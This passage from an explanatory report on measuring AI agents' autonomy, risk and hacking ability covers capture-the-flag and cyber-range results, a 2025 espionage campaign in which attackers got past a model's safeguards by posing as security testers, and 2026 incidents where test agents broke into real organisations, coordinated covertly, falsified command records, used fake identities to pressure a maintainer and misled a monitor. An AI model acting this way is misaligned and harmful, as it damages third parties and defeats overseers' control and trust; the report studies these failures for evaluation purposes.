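| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
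| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

A developer can move the same model, with the same tools, between these levels by changing when it must ask for approval. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the harness can contain approval checkpoints, which limit what the agent may do alone, and that other software around the model determines which tools it can reach. A developer can change either without retraining the model. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator is highly autonomous but can do very little, while a much stronger agent with many tools has low autonomy if it must ask before every step.

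A higher autonomy level does not always mean more danger. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 5 agent that earns money alone and a level 4 agent that can do so once a user clicks to approve. The first would pass a test of unaided performance and the second would fail it, although their risks are similar. For such cases, they propose an assisted evaluation, in which an agent first attempts a task alone and then gets increasing help until it succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level. The test is useful, but it measures how much autonomy an agent can use well, which depends on its capability. Finding out how much autonomy a developer has given the agent requires inspecting the product.

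Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an agent's affordances from its permissions, which are its authorisations to use them. For example, a company could give an agent the affordance of access to its bank account, but permit it to spend no more than $50 without approval. They argue for starting with access on practical grounds, because companies can restrict affordances and permissions today, while nobody yet understands well how capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control.

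### Scoring one model in two roles

Some researchers want to turn such descriptions into a number. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a risk score for each action an agent might take:

risk score = 100 × Σ(u × Σ(p × s)) / Σu

Here s is a rating from 0 to 1 for one dimension of risk, such as privacy, in one context, p is the context's share of that dimension, and u is the dimension's weight. Under the sample thresholds, the agent may go ahead if the score is below 30, needs extra safeguards from 30 up to 60, and must refer the action to a person at 60 or above.

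Suppose a company uses a model to handle invoices. As a read-only assistant, the model can read an invoice and summarise it for a clerk. As a connected agent, it can also email the supplier, pay the invoice and change the payment system's code. The ratings below are invented, and higher numbers mean more risk. The five dimensions come from a case study in *AURA*, and each has a single context, so p is 1.

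| | Read invoice | Email supplier | Pay invoice | Change code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Autonomy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reversibility | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Cascading impact | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Score with equal weights** | 12 | 42 | 56 | 62 |
| **Score with double weight on reversibility** | 10 | 47 | 62 | 58 |

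The model's benchmark results are identical in both roles, but the highest risk score rises from 12 to 62. That difference is the main attraction of the method. The weights are a problem, however, because changing them changes which actions need a person's approval, even when the model and the company stay the same. With equal weights, a person has to approve changes to the code but not payments, and the opposite is true if reversibility counts double.

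Every number in the calculation rests on judgement. People or a language model supply the ratings and weights, and someone has to choose the thresholds. Satta Chiris and Mishra chose their core dimensions by comparing 11 governance frameworks and picking the concerns that most of them share, such as accountability and fairness. Those concerns show what the frameworks' writers care about, which may differ from what predicts damage. The scale is also inconsistent. The formula gives scores from 0 to 100, but the case study scores an agent signing up for a website at 0.58 and treats it as a medium risk. Software that applied the sample thresholds literally would let the sign-up go ahead without asking anyone.

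A single score for a whole agent could hide rare but risky actions. If the invoice agent reads 98 invoices and pays two, its average score with equal weights is about 13, almost the same as the read-only assistant's. Tools can also be riskier in combination than separately. As Stein explains, an agent that reads the open web is more likely to encounter text written to manipulate it, and it can carry out harmful instructions only if it also has tools to act. An evaluator who rates reading and emailing separately may miss the danger of an agent that can do both.

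### What the scores can predict

Any record of an agent's access goes out of date quickly. Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, but users could invalidate the certificate at any time by connecting a new tool that can alter a database. Access can also widen without new software, as when Claude Code's users stop approving each step. *AURA* includes a similar feature that can let an agent complete low-risk sign-ups alone once a user has regularly approved them. To keep an accurate record, a company would have to log permissions continuously, not only at release.

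An agent may also gain access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions. An agent that can run code may also write tools it lacks. Coding agents already help build many tools, and the share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. People still direct much of this work. Stein notes that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own as needed.

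One response is to classify agents by what they can do with their tools. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which introduces a framework for governing agents, treats running code and changing an agent's permissions as capabilities and matches controls to them. This avoids assessing thousands of similar tools one by one. Assessors still need to know where the agent operates, because running code on an isolated test machine is far less dangerous than running it on a bank's servers.

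Nobody has yet shown that any of these scores predicts harm. *AURA* includes a case study but no data on outcomes, and Anthropic describes its risk ratings as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. A proper test would score many deployed agents and count the incidents each caused over the following year. Researchers could then see whether the scores predicted incidents better than benchmark results or a simple count of agents with payment and code tools. That would require companies to share records of both permissions and failures, and severe incidents might still be too rare for a clear result.

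Knowing that an agent lacks access to a system still helps predict what harm it can do. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake, which they could do only because their tools reached those systems. An agent with no way to write to a database cannot delete it, however high its benchmark scores, though it can still give bad advice to a person who has that access.

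## Computer attacks: puzzles, simulated networks and real campaigns

An agent that can break into computers can gain access that people did not give it. Researchers measure this ability with short hacking puzzles and simulated attacks on whole networks. They can also compare the results with real attacks in which people used AI, a comparison that is not yet possible for most other severe harms.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

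In a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, a system has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, by exploiting a flaw that the puzzle's makers planted. A program can check the flag immediately, and no real computer is at risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 puzzles. The easiest 18 are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight are for experts with at least ten years' experience.

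No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so the puzzles could hardly show which model was better.

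The puzzles also became easy for people with no hacking skills. In an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, the leading chatbots of August 2025 gave people no statistically significant advantage on a set of CTFs. Even with eight hours, people almost never solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026 and instructions with no real security knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The second study changed both the models and the way people used them, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each.

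Once models solve nearly everything in a test, better models have little room to score higher. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to run GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of different lengths, and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
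| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and devices (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The models look almost equal on the first row, but Astra succeeded more than twice as often as Sol on multi-stage attacks and real products. Avoiding detection is the exception among the short tasks, because neither model came near the maximum score and Astra was hardly better than Sol. This skill matters far more in an attack on a company with a security team than in a puzzle.

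FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, so a model may have to find one that nobody knew about. Astra did this several times. Predicting which targets will be hard is difficult. Sol solved 14% of the challenges that Irregular had labelled easy and 17% of those it had labelled hard. Neither model solved any in the top category, and Astra did not break into any fully hardened target.

### Time horizons for hacking

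AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate time horizons, much as METR does with software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80% and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

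Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends, but AISI could not determine by how much. Only six puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but results under it understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

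Another problem with measuring a puzzle's difficulty by how long it takes a person is that the longest puzzles are not necessarily the hardest for a model. GPT-5.5 failed in more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, but it solved five of the six longest puzzles every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. AISI had also timed people on only a little over a third of its puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest.

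### The Last Ones

A real attack links many such skills. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or correct their own mistakes. To measure how well models link skills, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

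On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. However, the later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones twice, and later reported three finishes.

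By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had come close to completing the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run privately, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. This delay matters for defenders because GLM-5.2's developer cannot monitor private copies or withdraw them.

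The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks because AISI put weaknesses in it, it has no defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. AISI tells the models to attack, so the range does not measure whether a model would attack unprompted, as some agents have in other tests.

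### From steps to a finished attack

The average number of steps a model completes doesn't show how often it finishes. A model would average 16 steps if it always got stuck after step 16, or if it failed at the first step in half its runs and finished the other half.

Suppose instead that every step has the same chance of success, p, and that one failure ends the attack. If the steps are independent, then:

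P(finish) = p³²

If the agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it would finish the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% it would finish about 19% of the time, and at 99% about 72%. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump if evaluators count only finished attacks.

Under the same assumptions, the average number of completed steps is p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p). Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 implies about a 95.3% chance of completing each step, so about 22% of its runs should have finished, but none of its ten did. Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies a 97.6% chance per step, so 46% of its runs should have finished, compared with the 30% that AISI observed in April. With only ten runs per model, chance could explain either difference, but both would also occur if models tended to stall at some much harder steps.

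Mythos Preview's runs fit that explanation. Its ten attempts in April completed about 220 steps in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going, and the step count does not show which.

These figures change a great deal if the agent can recover from errors. The table gives the chance of finishing all 32 steps if the agent notices each failure and can retry that step.

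| Success per try | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time and can retry each step twice is more likely to finish an attack than one that succeeds 99% of the time and can't retry. Restarting the whole attack helps much less than retrying individual steps. At a 95% success rate per step, two complete attempts give a 35% chance of finishing at least once, compared with 92% for a single attempt with one retry per step. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, so better error recovery may explain much of the later improvement.

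Repeating the whole attempt can still give an attacker a good chance of success, if each attempt costs little. At Mythos Preview's 30% success rate, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of finishing at least once, and ten give 97%. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so ten would cost about $850. An attacker may not have to start over each time, since Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier work against a target.

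Defenders make retries riskier. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each try at a step and can retry as often as it likes, but each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. Its chance of finishing 32 steps is then about 45%. If each failure has a 50% chance of raising the alarm, this drops to about 2%. The Last Ones doesn't measure this risk of detection, so an agent that finishes it could have a high or a very low chance of success against a company that watches its network.

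### A harder range

AISI spent five months building a better-protected range called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. That result suggests a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, adds that GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, an older range, so Zero Energy could separate models that the older range no longer could.

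The network had no planted route for the models to find. The models worked out and tested their own methods, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cyber capability.

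AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better harnesses, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. But the test conditions also helped the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, one of Windows' usual protections did not work in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. The results can therefore be a lower bound on what the models can do and still overstate their chances against a well-defended company.

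Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's official adviser on computer security, made a similar distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. The lack of defenders in the test should reassure those companies less, because many of them have few defenders themselves.

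### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. If that means three to six, the attackers succeeded against 10% to 20% of their targets.

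Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the individual operations in the attacks. People chose the targets and built the software that divided each attack into small tasks. They also got around Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security companies testing defences. During each attack, people decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take.

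These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. That person was an approver, level 4 of 5 on the autonomy scale by Feng and colleagues. Because a person was involved, such an attack would count as a failure in a test of unaided performance.

The attackers also had to check Claude's work, because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In a CTF, by contrast, a program checks each flag and rejects a false one at once.

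Some outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared, partly because Anthropic had published no technical evidence that others could check. Anthropic also named none of the victims. It based the 80% to 90% on the speed, volume and pattern of activity, which measure how much Claude did but not how important each part was. Anthropic sees only what happens through Claude, so its data leave out any work the attackers did with other tools, and the true share done by AI could be lower. The company has a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, though admitting that spies misused it is also embarrassing. It is plausible that people directed an agent that did most of the routine work, but the percentages are Anthropic's estimates and nobody else has confirmed them.

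Since then, AI-assisted attacks have hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from polishing a fraudulent email to running most of a break-in, so a count of such incidents is a poor measure of what the systems can do. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to let attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals. In the calculation of attempts, access and success, greater scale means more attempts, as in the 2025 campaign, where the attackers could pursue many targets at once even though most of the break-ins apparently failed.

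### Which measure warned first

Puzzle tests of capability gave the earliest warning. Models began to solve AISI's expert-level puzzles in April 2025, about five months before Anthropic detected the campaign. Before disclosing the campaign, Anthropic had also argued that AI had become useful for cyber operations, citing evaluations in which cyber capabilities doubled in six months.

Nobody had established which scores indicated that a model was dangerous. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) criticised OpenAI for ruling out dangerous cyber capabilities in its models without saying what result would change that conclusion. One of those models, Deep Research, had scored 70% on professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges.

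RAND's trial with people would have been a misleading forecast of the campaign because it matched a different threat, a novice with a chatbot. It found no significant benefit from the chatbots of August 2025, only weeks before Anthropic detected GTG-1002. Most of RAND's participants struggled with hard puzzles and used AI as an adviser, while the spies were professionals who had built a harness that let the model act.

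The Last Ones gave a later but more accurate warning of what a model could do by itself. The number of steps models completed showed progress before any model finished, and in April 2026 AISI specified the kind of network at risk. But people can take over where an agent gets stuck, so anyone who waited for a finished run before taking the danger seriously would have been about seven months too late for GTG-1002. That campaign is the best evidence of how attackers combine people and AI, but this evidence became available only after the break-ins.

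Evaluators might have warned of such a campaign earlier and more accurately by giving skilled attackers an agent on a cyber range and measuring how much further and faster they got. AISI did not measure this on Zero Energy, even though GTG-1002 had already shown that attackers work with agents.

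## When agents under test acted on real systems

In 2026, while companies and AISI were testing agents' hacking skills, some agents attacked real systems without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, and AISI caught an agent trying to deceive a software developer. Other incidents that year involved Meta, Google and Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

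### The breach of Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI examining the records. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

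About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and gained access to private databases and code. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

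ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken with the flaw that the instructions allow. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They had already worked out the answers, but they assumed that a scoring program would read their records and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. Most attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how this program worked. OpenAI wasn't using one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

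The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

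The scale of the breach is well established, because the investigators traced well over 95% of the message board's activity to agents in their data. The agents' motives are less certain, because the investigators could not run the research model themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of some of their own commands, apparently as small experiments.

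### Real companies inside Anthropic's exercises

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Each happened during a capture-the-flag puzzle set in a fictional company's network. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

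| Model | Runs | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including a database | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software package, then a security company's database | Considered the possibility and decided it was in a simulation |
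| Internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually stopped |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic might have counted no incidents if it had waited for victims to complain.

In September Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times, and also broke into an outside organisation's system. That brought the total to four incidents in seven runs, each with a single copy of Claude working alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

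### The maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

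In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

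AISI found no evidence that these runs caused real harm, but warned that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it. A second testing organisation disclosed cases the same day, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some of the attempts succeeded.

### Persistence through notes and accounts

These agents continued after setbacks that would have ended a shorter test. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to publish its software package, but it succeeded only after about 1,400 actions. In between, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number it could use, and briefly tried to get money to pay for one.

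At OpenAI, the work also outlasted individual agents. When the agent that started the message board had nearly used up its budget, it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

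AISI saw a smaller version of this. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. A time horizon can't measure progress that carries over from one agent to the next, because each of METR's runs starts afresh.

This persistence contrasts with the business trials, in which models from the same year found hardly any customers. Unlike a break-in, a sale needs the other party's agreement, and Mythos 5 also failed when it needed a maintainer to agree.

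### Counting rare events

Three incidents occurred in 141,006 runs, a rate of one in 47,000, or about 21 per million. The incidents involved six runs, which is one in 23,500, or about 43 per million. The incident rate is the better basis for statistics because the four Opus 4.7 runs used the same faulty exercise and attacked the same company. Three incidents are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate extends from about 4 to 62 per million.

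The choice of denominator matters even more. Anthropic's first review covered runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Its second covered 481 million transcripts, most of which gave Claude no such opportunity. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, which makes the same conduct look thousands of times rarer than it did in the first review.

A test with no incidents only sets an upper limit on the rate. If each run has a probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

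p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without an incident | Highest plausible rate | Incidents in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 141,000 | 0.002% | 21 |

The five other models in AISI's tests had no incidents in a combined 44 runs, which is compatible with an incident rate of up to about 7%. At Anthropic's rate of 21 per million, a developer who ran 1,000 similar tests before release would have had a 2% chance of seeing any incident.

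The rule also assumes that runs are independent, but OpenAI's weren't. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them joined the attack. But among the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% joined. OpenAI would not have discovered this by testing agents one at a time, however many runs it did.

For this reason, it helps to split the rate into two parts:

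rate of incidents = how often the situation arises × how often the model crosses the line in it

Anthropic later estimated the second part by simulating a flag exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. The incidents were rare mainly because the situation was rare. The developer would have learned more from a few dozen runs in that situation than from 100,000 ordinary ones, but would have had to think of the situation first.

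### Which measures gave warning

Capability tests had shown that the models could break into computers. This finding was more relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, which required advanced skills, than to Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude used basic, well-known techniques. Greater capability also did not mean worse conduct. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison, took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs of the same simulation, less than half as often as Mythos 5.

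The models' conduct in other tests was a better indication. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so much that METR could not get a usable time horizon for it. Anthropic had reported that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and that Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. In each case the model was willing to act improperly to complete a task, but none of these cases showed that a model would keep attacking an outside organisation for hours.

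The clearest warning came from OpenAI's own field data. An OpenAI technical report records that agents communicated in unexpected ways in May and that they compromised a shared internal system, causing an outage in early July. OpenAI paused some of its tests, replaced the system and restarted on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

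Anthropic's alignment tests before release gave no such warning. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The tests also did not reveal the importance of a choice made in training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it more useful, a decision the company now considers a mistake.

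A written list of Claude's permissions would also have been wrong, because everyone involved believed the exercises had no internet connection. To measure access, evaluators have to test what an agent can actually reach.

### Two tests of staying in scope

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the propensity test that OpenAI built after the breach, but worse in a simulation by AISI. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

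| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an attack on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results can be correct because the tests count different things. OpenAI's test counts any move beyond the authorised target, while AISI's counts only completed attacks, which a model must be both willing and able to carry out. Astra is much more able, finishing 59% of multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests against 27% for Sol. If the same success rates applied in AISI's simulation, Astra would have attempted the attack in about 49% of runs and Sol in about 23%. Skill and willingness would then each account for about a factor of two in the gap between the models. This estimate is rough because the success rates come from different tasks.

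The situations differed too. OpenAI lists its test as a "honeypot", a trap that offers the model a forbidden route. OpenAI designed it around a known incident and had also changed Astra's training to improve alignment. Astra may have learned to avoid this kind of trap without becoming equally careful elsewhere. It may also have recognised the trap. In the system card, its report on Astra's safety testing, OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results can show. It also reports a broader comparison on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a real improvement but much smaller than a fall from 48% to zero.

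The Next Web (2026) pointed out that when Astra came out, nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced the company's figures. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in AISI's tests, Astra still went out of scope in a minority of cases when the task stated the limits explicitly.

Anthropic's simulations show how much a propensity score can depend on the situation, even when one company runs all the tests.

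| Model | Severely harmful action in a flag exercise | Tried to leave its test environment | Attacked a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who saw only the last column would have cleared Mythos 5, which had already attacked real systems. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the test could detect misconduct. More runs of the same test would not have helped. The 3/n rule limits the error from having too few runs, but it does not account for situations that the test leaves out.

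### Mistaking the real world for a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually worry that this ability will make a model behave better in tests than in real use. In 2026, however, some models mistook the real world for a test.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet it had reached was a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of cases.

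Further experiments suggest that the model's stated belief did not control its behaviour. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. The model stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns after the reminder.

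Opus 4.7 made a different error. It usually described the company as real but claimed to have permission to attack it. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not allowed, the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems fell from 69% to 23%.

In July Anthropic accepted the models' explanation that they thought everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that view and described the conduct as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest, but the model answered inconsistently, acknowledging possible harm in 27% of cases when told that its answer was private and in 13% otherwise.

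Biased reasoning also misled one of the safeguards. Anthropic had an AI monitor review the Mythos 5 run, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the monitor reviewed the actions without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

This makes simulated tests of propensity hard to interpret. In Anthropic's flag exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. The 31% for Opus 5 overstates the danger if the model would stop in the real world, but it may be closer to the truth if the model can make Mythos 5's mistake.

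### Faulty tests and faulty models

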